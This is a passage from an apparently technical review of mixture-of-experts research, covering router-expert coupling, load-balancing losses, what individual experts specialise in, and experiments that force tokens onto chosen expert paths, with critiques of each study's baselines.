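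Ahrac and colleagues tested whether experts in OLMoE use the information along the router direction by removing it from the experts' inputs, one layer at a time. They kept the selection of experts and the experts' weights fixed, so any change had to come from the experts' computation. As controls, they separately removed 32 other directions, which they derived from the same experts' input matrices and made perpendicular to the router direction. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the prediction loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control. In layer 13, the loss fell slightly.

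The median makes the router direction look more exceptional than it was. Of the 33 directions, it was the most damaging to remove in only one layer, though it was among the five most damaging in 14. The largest ratio, in layer 12, compares a rise of 0.089 with one of 0.0016. The controls also remove a different amount of the input. The router selects an expert because the hidden state has a high dot product with that expert's router direction, so we expect the component along that direction to be unusually large. Controls that removed equally large components would make a fairer comparison.

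### Strengthening the coupling, or replacing the router

Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, start from the view that ordinary training leaves routers and experts too loosely coupled. They add a loss that ties them together directly. Each router direction, with some random noise, stands in for the tokens that its expert receives. They feed this proxy token $i$ into the gate matrix of every expert $j$ and call the length of the result $M_{ij}$. With $n$ experts, the loss is

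$$L_{ERC} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \Big[\max(M_{ij} - \alpha M_{ii},\, 0) + \max(M_{ji} - \alpha M_{ii},\, 0)\Big]$$

The first term of the loss penalises an expert if its response to another expert's proxy exceeds $\alpha$ times the response of that proxy's own expert. The second penalises an expert if its response to another expert's proxy exceeds $\alpha$ times its response to its own. Suppose expert 1 responds to its own proxy with strength $M_{11} = 10$, and expert 2 responds to the same proxy with strength $M_{12} = 8$. This adds nothing to the first term at $\alpha = 1$, but adds 3 at $\alpha = 0.5$. A lower $\alpha$ therefore pushes the experts to differ more.

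In models with 3 billion weights and 64 experts per layer, trained on 500 billion tokens, the loss raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks. In models with 15 billion weights and 256 experts, it raised all eight reported scores by 0.4 to 2.2 points. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 63.2 to 64.6. These gains suggest that ordinary training couples routers and experts less closely than would be useful, which fits with the uneven correlations in the released models.

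More specialisation was not always better. With 64 experts, the best value of $\alpha$ was 1, the weakest of the four settings Lv and colleagues compared, although all four beat the ordinary model. With 256 experts, the best value was 0.5. They suggest that a layer with few experts needs generalists, because the eight it selects must together handle any token, whereas a layer with many experts has more combinations to choose from. But the model with 256 experts was also twice as deep, so the number of experts may not be the only reason the best value changed.

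Ahrac and colleagues instead replaced the learned router altogether. If router directions mainly summarise the hidden states sent to each expert, an explicit average should work about as well. Their K-means router, named after a standard clustering method, gives each expert a centroid $c_i$ and updates it at every step:

$$c_i \leftarrow 0.99\, c_i + 0.01\, \bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average hidden state that the expert has just received. The router scores a token by its cosine similarity to each centroid and adds a balancing bias like the one described earlier. It has no weights for gradient descent to train. They compared it with learned routers in models with 1 billion weights, each trained on about 50 billion tokens:

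| Router | Busiest expert's excess load | Perplexity, training text | Perplexity, C4 web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, auxiliary loss | 53% | 15.09 | 20.54 |
| Learned, biases | 8% | 15.01 | 20.40 |
| K-means, biases | 4% | 15.40 | 21.01 |

The K-means router balanced the load best, but its perplexity on the training text was 2.6 per cent higher than that of the learned router with biases. The gap was largest on rare tokens and on tokens whose sixth- and seventh-ranked experts had nearly equal scores. An average of typical tokens represents these tokens poorly.

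Ahrac and colleagues conclude that tracking centroids captures a substantial part of what learned routers do, but their experiment shows only that a model can train well with a K-means router. Experts adapt to whichever tokens they receive, so different routing rules might give similar perplexity. DeepSeek-V4, for example, assigns tokens to experts in its first three MoE layers by a fixed function of the token's identity. Comparing the K-means router with a fixed random router would show how much the centroids contribute to performance. Measuring the overlap between the K-means router's selections and the learned router's would show whether the two work alike.

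### Why do router directions grow alike?

The router directions were much more alike in the table's learned router trained with an auxiliary balancing loss than in the one trained with biases. Ahrac and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between router directions in three of the nine layers. It was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the auxiliary loss, but 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with biases. They attribute the difference to the auxiliary loss, which sends a gradient along $x$ to every router direction, whether or not the router selected that expert. Because hidden states have a non-zero average, they argue, all the router directions accumulate that average and become more alike.

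We can check this by working out the gradient of $L_{bal} = N\sum_i f_i P_i$, which flows only through the probabilities, as *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also notes. For one token in a batch of $B$, the gradient of router direction $w_j$ is $\beta_j x$, with

$$\beta_j = \frac{N}{B}\, p_j \Big(f_j - \sum_i f_i p_i\Big)$$

Adding the coefficients over all experts gives zero, because the probabilities sum to one:

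$$\sum_j \beta_j = \frac{N}{B}\Big(\sum_j f_j p_j - \sum_i f_i p_i\Big) = 0$$

In the four-expert example, if every token in the batch looked like $x = (2, 1)$, the coefficients for the whole batch would be 0.203, 0.075, −0.227 and −0.051. Gradient descent moves the overloaded experts' router directions away from $x$ and the idle experts' towards it, without changing their average. Plain gradient descent on the balancing loss therefore can't add the same component to every router direction. The coefficients are also zero when the load is perfectly even, although Ahrac and colleagues describe them as non-zero for every token and expert.

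The prediction loss has the same property in a softmax router, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the selection nor the probabilities. Balancing could still raise the cosine similarity by shrinking the differences between router directions without changing their average. But starting from 64 random router directions of equal length, the differences would have to shrink about tenfold to produce a similarity of 0.6, so this shrinkage seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

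The auxiliary run also used a router z-loss, a penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) gives its formula, which for a single token is

$$L_z = \Big(\log \sum_i e^{z_i}\Big)^2$$

The gradient of the z-loss with respect to $w_j$ is $2 p_j \big(\log \sum_i e^{z_i}\big)\, x$, so the coefficient of $x$ has the same sign for every expert. With 64 experts and scores near zero early in training, the logarithm is about 4.2, and each step pushes all the router directions away from $x$. If hidden states share a direction, these steps give the router directions a common component that points against it. The z-loss therefore produces a common component directly, which the balancing loss can't do under plain gradient descent.

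AdamW can also give the router directions a common component. Suppose one expert is overloaded and three are idle, with gradient coefficients of 0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. These sum to zero, but AdamW rescales the gradients, so the four steps can be about the same size. One router direction then moves away from $x$ and three move towards it, which moves the average towards $x$. The z-loss has the opposite effect, so checking whether the common component points along or against the average hidden state would help distinguish the two explanations.

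None of the models Ahrac and colleagues trained separates these causes. Another of their models used the biases and a balancing loss computed within each sequence, without a z-loss, but they report only its perplexity and load. Lv and colleagues trained their ordinary 3-billion-weight model with AdamW and a balancing loss, and its router directions had an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.15. They don't mention a z-loss, but they may have used one, because their code builds on OLMoE, whose recipe includes it. Their model therefore doesn't settle the question either, but it shows that training with a balancing loss need not make router directions alike.

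### What a common component does to routing

A router can distinguish between experts even when their router directions are similar. Each direction can be written as $w_i = \bar{w} + d_i$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average. The score is then $\bar{w} \cdot x + d_i \cdot x$, and the first term is the same for every expert. For example, the router directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96. For $x = (2, 1)$, the scores change from 2 and 1 to 11 and 10. Both rise by 9, so the selection and the softmax probabilities don't change.

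The softmax responds to the differences between experts, whatever the size of the shared component. Ahrac and colleagues write instead that it has less information for distinguishing experts when the differences are small relative to that component. The router's ability to distinguish experts depends on how much the $d_i$ differ along the directions in which hidden states vary, which the cosine similarities don't measure. The perplexities of the two models, 15.09 and 15.01, give little sign that the auxiliary run's router had lost much useful information.

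The common component also makes the removal experiment in OLMoE harder to interpret, since OLMoE was trained with both the balancing loss and the z-loss. If its router directions share a large component, removing one expert's router direction from the input also removes information common to all of them. We could test this by removing a different expert's router direction instead. If that did nearly as much damage, the original result would have little to do with the match between an expert and its own router direction.

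### Shared directions in the hidden states

Wang and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about balancing from a different starting point. Their Proposition 2 writes the hidden state of token $t$ as $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is shared by all tokens and the individual parts $\xi_t$ average to zero. They replace the usual balancing loss with the squared distance between the average softmax probabilities and a perfectly even spread. When the scores are small, each probability is approximately a linear function of the scores, so the individual parts cancel in the average. With $N$ experts, this leaves

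$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_i \big(w_i \cdot \mu - \bar{w} \cdot \mu\big)^2$$

The loss is lowest when $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. Suppose $\mu = (2, 0)$ and the router directions are (1, 1) and (0, −1). The shared part gives expert 1 an advantage of 2 on every token. Balancing could change the router directions to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), so that $\mu$ adds 1 to both scores and only the second coordinate affects the choice. The average router direction is (0.5, 0) before and after. Balancing thus stops the shared part of the hidden states from affecting the choice of expert, without requiring the router directions to be perpendicular to it.

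Wang and colleagues measured how much of the router's weight in trained models lies along the main direction shared by the hidden states. The router largely suppressed this direction in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained with a balancing loss and AdamW. They saw no suppression in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which were trained with Muon and no auxiliary loss. Muon is an optimiser that makes each update to a matrix about equally strong in all the directions the update affects. The two pairs differ in both balancing and optimiser. The measure also uses whole router directions, while the proposition concerns only the differences between them. A router with a large $\bar{w}$ along $\mu$ could satisfy the proposition perfectly and still show no suppression.

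In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, Hernanz (2026) tested the prediction more directly by measuring the gap between the highest and lowest average scores among the experts. Hernanz trained models with 32 experts per layer and bias-based balancing, using three random seeds per setting. Adding a balancing loss narrowed the gap in the first MoE layer for every seed, whether the model was trained with AdamW, Muon, or Muon everywhere except the router. This fits Proposition 2, although the routers used a sigmoid instead of the softmax.

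A further experiment shows that the shared part of the hidden states caused experts to be overloaded. In the smaller of Hernanz's two models, the hidden states entering the first router had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 under Muon and 0.07 under AdamW. Soon after the learning rate peaked, the busiest expert received 3.3 to 4.7 times its fair share of tokens under Muon. When Hernanz subtracted the batch's average hidden state from the input to this router alone, that load fell to between 1.11 and 1.16 times the fair share, about the same as under AdamW. The prediction loss after 3,000 steps changed by no more than 0.0012, so the router didn't need the shared part to choose useful experts.

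Biases deal with the same problem more slowly, without changing the router directions. With a bias step of 0.001, the gap between two biases can grow by at most 0.002 per training step, so cancelling a score advantage of 0.8 takes at least 400 steps. Until then, the favoured experts stay overloaded.

### Balancing over small or large batches

Whether the load counts as evenly shared among experts depends on which tokens training uses to compute the balancing loss. Large training runs split each batch into many small ones, and a small batch may contain text on only one subject. Suppose a layer has four experts and routes code only to experts 1 and 2, with probabilities of ½ each, and prose only to experts 3 and 4 in the same way. On a small batch of pure code, the balancing penalty is 2, twice its value for an even spread. On a large batch with equal amounts of code and prose, every expert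 receives a quarter of the tokens and the penalty is 1. Balancing over large batches therefore permits this specialisation, which balancing over small ones penalises.

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this difference and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that models balanced over small batches lost their specialisation and used the same experts for texts on different topics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, which prevents the router from finding informative directions. Proposition 2 also suggests that balancing over batches of pure code would train the router to ignore whatever distinguishes code from other text, because $\mu$ includes that information in such batches.

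### From random directions to settled routing

Shared directions can unbalance the load before the router has learned anything. Random router directions have different dot products with $\mu$, so some experts start with an advantage on every token. If $\mu$ is long compared with the individual parts $\xi_t$, the same few experts win on almost every token. This is one way experts can get the accidental early lead that sets off routing collapse.

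In *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that balance at random initialisation depends mainly on how diverse the hidden states are. In a deep transformer, the hidden states of different tokens can become very similar even with random weights. They recommend a scaling factor of $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, which they say improves both initial balance and stability. They also found that Muon preserved balance better during training. Hernanz saw the same advantage on average across layers when he trained without biases, but not in the first MoE layer, where Muon's busiest expert soon received 7.7 to 7.9 times its fair share, close to the maximum of 8.

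Once training is under way, coupling should make early routing choices persist. If an expert is useful for a token, gradient descent moves the expert's router direction towards the token's hidden state and adapts its input rows to the same state, so similar tokens become more likely to be routed to it. This fits Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that OLMoE's routing settles early in pretraining. Ahrac and colleagues examined 11 OLMoE checkpoints and found that router scores and expert responses were already correlated at step 5,000, 0.4 per cent of the way through their series. The correlation for the gate matrix rose until step 20,000, after which the correlations for both matrices declined but stayed positive.

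In a model that they followed from its random start, the correlation also rose early and then fell. It stayed higher than when they paired router directions with the wrong experts, so the link was specific to each pair. If router directions and experts kept accumulating the same hidden states, we would have no reason to expect the decline. Router directions could also keep changing after routing settles, because they could rotate together with the hidden states and leave every score the same.

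Hernanz notes that the first layer of OLMoE settles much later than the others. He also cites Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia trained with AdamW, biases and a balancing loss. Early in training, the busiest expert in its first MoE layer received 4.8 times as many tokens as it would have under an even split. After 12 trillion tokens, the ratio had risen to about 12, compared with about 1.2 in the median layer.

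## What a single expert specialises in

Once routing has settled, each expert receives mostly the same kinds of tokens from one checkpoint to the next. Researchers disagree about what those tokens have in common.

In the simplest account, experts divide text by broad domain, so one handles medicine and another handles code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that texts from different domains activated different experts in OLMoE, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains a similar comparison.

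Two other teams reached a different view in 2024. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues measured how much of each expert's input came from each part of the Pile. They found little variation between subjects and concluded that routing follows syntax more than topic. Xue and colleagues went further, concluding from OpenMoE that routing depended mainly on the token's identity and little on context.

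Herbst and colleagues consider both views incomplete and describe experts as fine-grained task specialists. For example, an expert may work only on LaTeX, but it performs a specific operation there, such as closing brackets.

Lasy and colleagues argue that text contains far more narrow kinds of content, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Their Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis is that an expert's micro-domains are mostly unrelated. If experts instead divided text by broad domain, each would handle similar micro-domains, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. In their study, one expert responded to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and to electronic components.

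### How RouterInterp describes an expert

The method that produced these examples, RouterInterp, starts from sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream just before a layer's attention step. For gpt-oss-20b, the SAE has 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active on a token, depending on the version. RouterInterp looks for the features that push tokens towards a particular expert, using the expert's routing margin:

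$$m_i = z_i - \tau_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the router score of expert $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects expert $i$ when its margin is positive. In the earlier example with four experts and $k = 2$, expert 2 scored 1.0. The second-highest score among the others was expert 3's 0.5, so expert 2's margin was 0.5.

The contribution of feature $f$ to this margin is

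$$c_{if} = a_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_f$ is its direction, and the gradient $\nabla m_i$ shows how the margin responds to changes in the hidden state. Suppose a feature with direction (0, 1) has an activation of 1. The gradient is the difference between the router directions of experts 2 and 3, which is (−0.5, 1.5), so the feature contributes 1.5. Removing it lowers the margin from 0.5 to −1.0, and expert 3 takes expert 2's place. In a real model the estimate is less exact, because removing a feature can change which expert sets the threshold.

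For each expert, Lasy and colleagues average a feature's positive contributions over the tokens that the router sent to that expert, then subtract the average over all other tokens. They assign each feature to at most one expert and keep the 45 with the highest values. For each of these, they collect two sets of passages in which the feature was active, one where the router chose the expert and one where it chose different experts. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, reads both sets and writes one description of the expert. It is instructed to merge features that show the same pattern and keep different patterns separate.

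To test a description, they gave it to another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, along with 100 new passages. The expert had processed tokens in 15 of them, and the model had to identify which. RouterInterp's descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Lists of the 100 tokens most often routed to each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, only slightly better than the 0.26 from answering yes to every passage. Descriptions that Claude wrote from whole passages, without SAE features, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b.

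Token identity was more useful in a separate test of how well the experts for individual tokens could be predicted. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, predictions from token identity had an F1 score of 0.30, compared with 0.73 for predictions from SAE features. In a later layer of OLMoE, the scores were 0.56 and 0.74. Token identity predicted the experts much better in OLMoE than in gpt-oss-20b, which may be one reason studies of different models disagree.

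### Do an expert's features belong together?

To test whether experts handle unrelated content, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features of each expert in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. A language model described each feature, and a clustering method sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average. In the last layer of OLMoE, the average was 10.8.

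Lasy and colleagues compare these figures with 1 group for an expert that covers a single domain and about 16.6 for features assigned at random. The random figure comes from the formula $50\,(1 - 0.98^{20})$, which assumes all 50 groups are the same size. If half of the features belonged to five large groups and the other half were spread evenly over the remaining 45, random assignment would give 13.4. Shuffling the real features between experts would give a better baseline.

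The figure of 1 is also too strict. Even a perfect division of 50 groups among 32 experts would give each expert 1.6 groups on average, and a domain as broad as medicine might cover several more. Assigning each feature to only one expert may also raise the count, because an expert whose most predictive features are assigned elsewhere is left with weaker ones among its 20. An average of 11.3 is still far from one coherent domain per expert, but the comparison may overstate or understate how close the features are to a random collection.

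The test is less informative about the task account, because the clustering method groups features by the meaning of their descriptions, which often depends on the subject. An expert that closes brackets in C code, LaTeX and bibliographies performs one operation, but its features could belong to three groups. A high count is therefore compatible with one task that occurs in many subjects. The expert for preprocessor directives and spices is harder to explain this way, but Lasy and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

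They also predicted routing more accurately when they kept more of each token's active features. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score rose from 0.28 with one feature to 0.79 with 128. They take this as a sign that experts respond to many concepts. But a router could also use many features to recognise a single domain, since different medical passages activate different medical features.

They repeated the Mixtral experiment by passing about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile through gpt-oss-20b, and the results help explain reports that experts specialise by domain. Most experts received tokens from each part no more often than those tokens occur in the collection, but some strongly favoured GitHub or arXiv.

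An expert can favour one domain even though most of its tokens come from others. Suppose code makes up 5 per cent of a collection but 20 per cent of one expert's tokens, four times its overall share. A chart of domain preferences would show that expert as a code specialist, although 80 per cent of its tokens would come from other text. Much of the disagreement between the domain account and the bundle account arises because researchers can measure either how an expert's use varies between domains or what all of its tokens have in common.

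### Why training might favour bundles

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce experts with unrelated features. One is that two features can share neurons with little interference if they seldom occur on the same token, as with superposition in the hidden state. A token in a recipe is unlikely to activate a feature for preprocessor directives, so an expert can use the same neurons for that feature and a cooking feature. Features for anatomy and disease often occur together, so they would interfere more.

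There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Related inputs often need similar processing, which one expert could do with the same weights. In addition, the router is a linear map, so features with similar directions tend to raise the scores of the same experts. If related features have similar directions, routing will tend to keep them together. This could explain why each expert's features occupied fewer groups than they would under random assignment.

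The second argument comes from load balancing. Balancing over small batches penalises experts that serve only one domain, as in the earlier example of code and prose, so each expert tends to receive some text from medicine, law and code. But one expert could receive the punctuation from every subject, so the argument supports specialisation in narrow tasks as much as in unrelated bundles.

The argument also depends on how training computes the load-balancing loss. OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens should cover many subjects, so the argument applies to OLMoE only if training balances the load over much smaller groups of tokens. Lasy and colleagues did not train models to test either argument.

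### Do single neurons in experts have one meaning?

Herbst and colleagues start inside the expert, with its neurons. Their probes on a few neurons at a time, introduced earlier, follow a method called k-sparse probing. For each of the 58 properties, they gave neuron $j$ the score

$$s_j = \big|\,\text{mean}(h_j \mid \text{property present}) - \text{mean}(h_j \mid \text{property absent})\,\big|$$

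where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation. They kept the $k$ neurons with the highest scores, for values of $k$ from 1 to 64, and trained a linear classifier on those alone. If a property is spread over many neurons, a probe with $k = 1$ should do poorly and improve as $k$ grows.

Herbst and colleagues applied this method to six MoE models and six dense models, which have a single feed-forward network in each layer. The MoE models often came close to their best scores with one neuron, while the dense models needed more. OLMoE also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total weights but uses roughly seven times as many per token. They conclude that sparse routing, rather than size, makes neurons less polysemantic.

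The comparison gives MoE models an advantage unrelated to the meaning of their neurons. For each property, Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any layer of a dense model and from any expert in an MoE model. At $k = 1$, the best result for OLMo-7B comes from 32 candidate neurons, one per layer, while the best for OLMoE comes from 1,024, one for each of the 64 experts in each of its 16 layers.

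With more candidate neurons, it is more likely that one will score high by luck. Each OLMoE expert is probed only on the tokens routed to it, on average about 625 of the 5,000, and a quarter of these serve as the test set. Suppose every candidate neuron in both models truly classifies 85 per cent of tokens correctly. The best of 1,024 independent scores would then be about 94 per cent, while the best of OLMo-7B's 32, with larger test sets, would be about 87 per cent. This assumes that Herbst and colleagues chose the best neuron on the same tokens used for the reported score. They don't mention using separate tokens.

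Restricting the probe to an expert's own tokens can also unbalance the samples, which originally contain equal numbers of tokens with and without the property. If 95 per cent of the tokens that reach an expert are LaTeX, a probe that always predicts LaTeX has an F1 score of 0.97, whatever the neuron does. Choosing the best expert favours such cases, and Herbst and colleagues don't mention restoring the balance. Some of the advantage at $k = 1$ may therefore come from how the router sorts tokens.

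The number of candidates also complicates Herbst and colleagues' finding that sparser routing goes with cleaner neurons. Mixtral, the least sparse MoE model they tested, has 256 experts in total, while the sparser Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. Comparing OLMoE with OLMo-7B controls for total size, but they report no control for the number of candidates. They could add one by dividing each layer of OLMo-7B into random groups of about 1,024 neurons, the size of an OLMoE expert, and choosing the best group. Both models would also need equally large, balanced samples, and the expert and group chosen would need to be tested on fresh data.

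An expert could handle several unrelated things even if each of its neurons were monosemantic, that is, had a single meaning. For example, one of OLMoE's 1,024-neuron experts could have a neuron for dates, another for French and a third for closing brackets. Lasy and colleagues make the same distinction between the meaning of an expert's parts and the meaning of the choice to use it.

### Labels for whole experts

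To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues looked for the tokens on which each expert had the largest effect on the residual stream. They measured the effect as $p_i \|E_i(x)\|$, the length of the expert's output multiplied by its routing weight. For each expert, they gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, 20 short passages containing such tokens, along with the next tokens that the expert's output most favoured, and used it to generate a label of 3 to 12 words.

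The labels cover all experts in 14 layers of three models. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes LaTeX brackets, and one in the layer before it completes terms from role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts. To test each label, a model used it to tell ten of that expert's passages from ten that had strongly activated other experts. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

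This higher score is not comparable with RouterInterp's 0.49, because half the passages in this test were positive, compared with 15 per cent in RouterInterp's. Answering yes every time would score 0.67 on this test and 0.26 on RouterInterp's. If RouterInterp's descriptions kept the same rates of hits and false alarms on a balanced test, they would score roughly 0.7. Lasy and colleagues also tried Herbst and colleagues' labelling method on their own test, where it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

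Most of the remaining difference may come from the choice of passages. Herbst and colleagues collected about 62,500 passages and, for each expert, kept the 40 that drew the strongest response. They used those 40 both to write the expert's label and to test it. Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions on passages containing any token the router had sent to the expert. An expert with one dominant role and ten weaker ones could score well on the first test and badly on the second.

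The two sets of instructions also favour different answers. Herbst and colleagues asked for a single role in one short sentence, which leaves little room to describe an expert with several roles. RouterInterp allows a separate description for each pattern, and a longer list can cover more of an expert's work.

One of the failed labels described an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the expert's 20 passages contained "i.e.". The expert also continued "An" to "Answers" and "j" to "jungle", and added a colon after drive letters. The label matched no wrong passages but only 30 per cent of the right ones. We could describe this expert as a bundle of unrelated word fragments or as a specialist in completing short beginnings.

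Herbst and colleagues also measured how far the tokens each expert receives and promotes differ from the layer's average. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and scored the difference from 0 (none) to 1 (no overlap). For the tokens promoted by the LaTeX expert, the score rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000. Scores in OLMoE's late layers were generally much higher with fine clusters than with broad ones, which they interpret as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks.

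Some increase is almost inevitable, because dividing clusters more finely can reveal differences but can't hide them. The low scores with broad clusters are better evidence against domain experts, since an expert whose output fell entirely within one of ten equally common clusters would score about 0.76. But an expert that promotes a few narrow sets of tokens from unrelated subjects would show the same pattern, so the measure can't distinguish it from an expert that performs a single task.

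Herbst and colleagues also ran what they call a causal check on ten randomly chosen experts from each of three OLMoE layers. For each expert, Gemini used the label to write 20 short texts, each with a trigger word on which the expert should be active and a target word that the expert should promote. For example, from a label about role-playing games, Gemini wrote a text about melee damage with "modifier" as the target. The researchers then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each contributed directly to the target's logit.

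On texts written for it, the labelled expert was usually the top contributor or among the top eight. But OLMoE selects eight experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On texts written for other experts, the labelled expert was absent 80 per cent of the time. Under even routing it would be absent 87.5 per cent of the time, so this figure alone doesn't show that the router was routing these texts away from it. But the labelled expert was selected more often on matching texts, which shows that labels can predict routing on new text.

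The check measures attribution and doesn't change the model. An expert's direct contribution can be large even if later layers would compensate for its absence. Finding out whether the output depends on the expert requires intervening on the routing.

### The same question in different words

If experts specialise in subjects or problems, we might expect two solutions to the same problem to use similar experts. Wang and colleagues tested this with 60 language models' solutions to 30 questions from a mathematics competition. They ran the solutions through three MoE models and recorded the experts that handled 80 per cent of each solution's tokens. As before, the overlap between two solutions is the number of experts they share divided by the number of distinct experts in the two sets.

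Wang and colleagues ran solutions written by different models through the same MoE model and compared the experts used for each. Solutions to the same question by two different models had an expert overlap of about 60 per cent, roughly the same as solutions to different questions by one model. Repeated solutions to one question by one model overlapped considerably more. The abstract could be misread as comparing the experts of different models, which would make little sense because expert 5 in one model has no relation to expert 5 in another.

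The finding suggests that how a solution is written affects expert use about as much as which question it answers. This is evidence against experts corresponding to particular mathematical problems, but not against experts specialising in domains, because every text was competition mathematics. The finding also fits the task account, since models differ in how they format equations and introduce steps.

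The overlap of 60 per cent is hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets. Two random sets would overlap by about 33 per cent if half of the experts handled 80 per cent of the tokens, and by 60 per cent if it took three-quarters of the experts to handle that share.

### Experts that serve every domain

Some experts seem to be active whatever the subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls them a "standing committee". Wang and colleagues, summarising this and related work, say that a small group of experts receives most of the routing weight in every domain, while others respond more to particular domains. They suggest that the committee reflects information that hidden states share across domains, such as common syntax.

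This is surprising because a small group of experts can't receive most of the tokens if load balancing keeps the load even over the training data. The layers could be poorly balanced, as the first MoE layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra was. The texts could also share something besides syntax. According to Wang and colleagues, these studies used short benchmark questions, mostly under 200 tokens. An expert that specialises in the format of exam questions would be active in every subject on such a test, even if it were rarely active elsewhere. Measuring the same experts on the model's training mixture would help distinguish these explanations.

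### Different neurons for different domains

An expert that serves several domains may still work differently in each. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* examines this in six MoE models. For a collection of texts, the researchers gave each neuron $j$ in expert $i$ an importance score:

$$I_{ij} = \|v_{ij}\| \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p_i(t)\, a_{ij}(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the expert's routing weight for token $t$, $a_{ij}(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $v_{ij}$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the output when its activation is 1. A neuron scores high if it adds a lot to the residual stream over the whole collection.

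Researchers selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for random sets.

Two samples from one domain could share neurons only because the router sends both to the same experts. To check this, the researchers calculated the overlap expected if each sample kept its number of neurons in each expert but the neurons were chosen at random. For example, if two samples each use 100 of an expert's 1,024 neurons, they should share about 10 by chance. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than this baseline, so samples from one domain tend to use the same neurons within an expert. The difference between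 domains also remained when the researchers divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert received.

These results are consistent with both domain preferences and mixed experts. Between 13 and 23 per cent of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons selected for one domain only. Together, they held 66 to 83 per cent of these neurons. Their share of the domain's tokens was also 4 to 26 percentage points larger than their share of tokens from other domains. But the same experts also processed tokens from other domains, using partly different neurons.

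The selected neurons depended on format as well as subject. When content was similar, multiple-choice questions and texts that called for a written answer shared 35 per cent of their selected neurons on average, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for two samples in the same format. This supports the suspicion that a standing committee found on exam questions may partly result from their format.

If an expert performed one operation in every domain, we would expect it to use mostly the same neurons in each. The differences therefore favour the bundle account, although a domain is a coarse category and may require different operations. Vocabulary explains only part of the differences, because most of the difference remained on tokens that occurred in all the domains.

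### One operation or several

The task and bundle accounts still differ on whether an expert applies the same kind of processing to its varied inputs. Lasy and colleagues ask whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing, and suggest that an expert may apply separate operations to its unrelated inputs. They also suggest studying sets of experts or expert paths, which may be easier to interpret than single experts.

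We could test the two accounts by combining RouterInterp with the neuron measure. We would choose two unrelated features that push tokens towards the same expert, such as those for preprocessor directives and spices. We would then randomly sample the tokens that each feature sends there, including those on which the expert has little effect. For each sample, we would record which neurons the expert uses and how its output changes the next-token logits.

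If the expert performs one task, the two samples should use largely the same neurons, and one short description should cover the expert's effect on both. The person writing the description should see only the expert's output, so that differences in subject don't influence it. If the expert performs several separate tasks, the samples should share few neurons beyond those expected by chance, and their effects should need separate descriptions. Comparing two samples with the same feature would show how much agreement to expect from a single task. Repeating the comparison for many pairs of features would show how many experts are of each kind, since one layer could easily contain both.

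## What changes when tokens are sent to chosen experts

*What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) forced tokens onto whole expert paths to test whether the choice of experts affects what a model writes. Its main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers.

### Forcing a token onto a path

To build a path for religion, they ran tokens such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" through the model and recorded each token's top-scoring expert at every layer. The most common one became the target expert $j^*$ for that layer. As the model generated text, they added a fixed bias to the target expert's score,

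$$\tilde z_{j^*} = z_{j^*} + 8$$

usually in layers 16 to 31, and left the other scores alone. The target expert then joins the selection, and the router picks the other seven as usual. For comparison, they gave the same bias to a random path, with one randomly drawn expert per layer.

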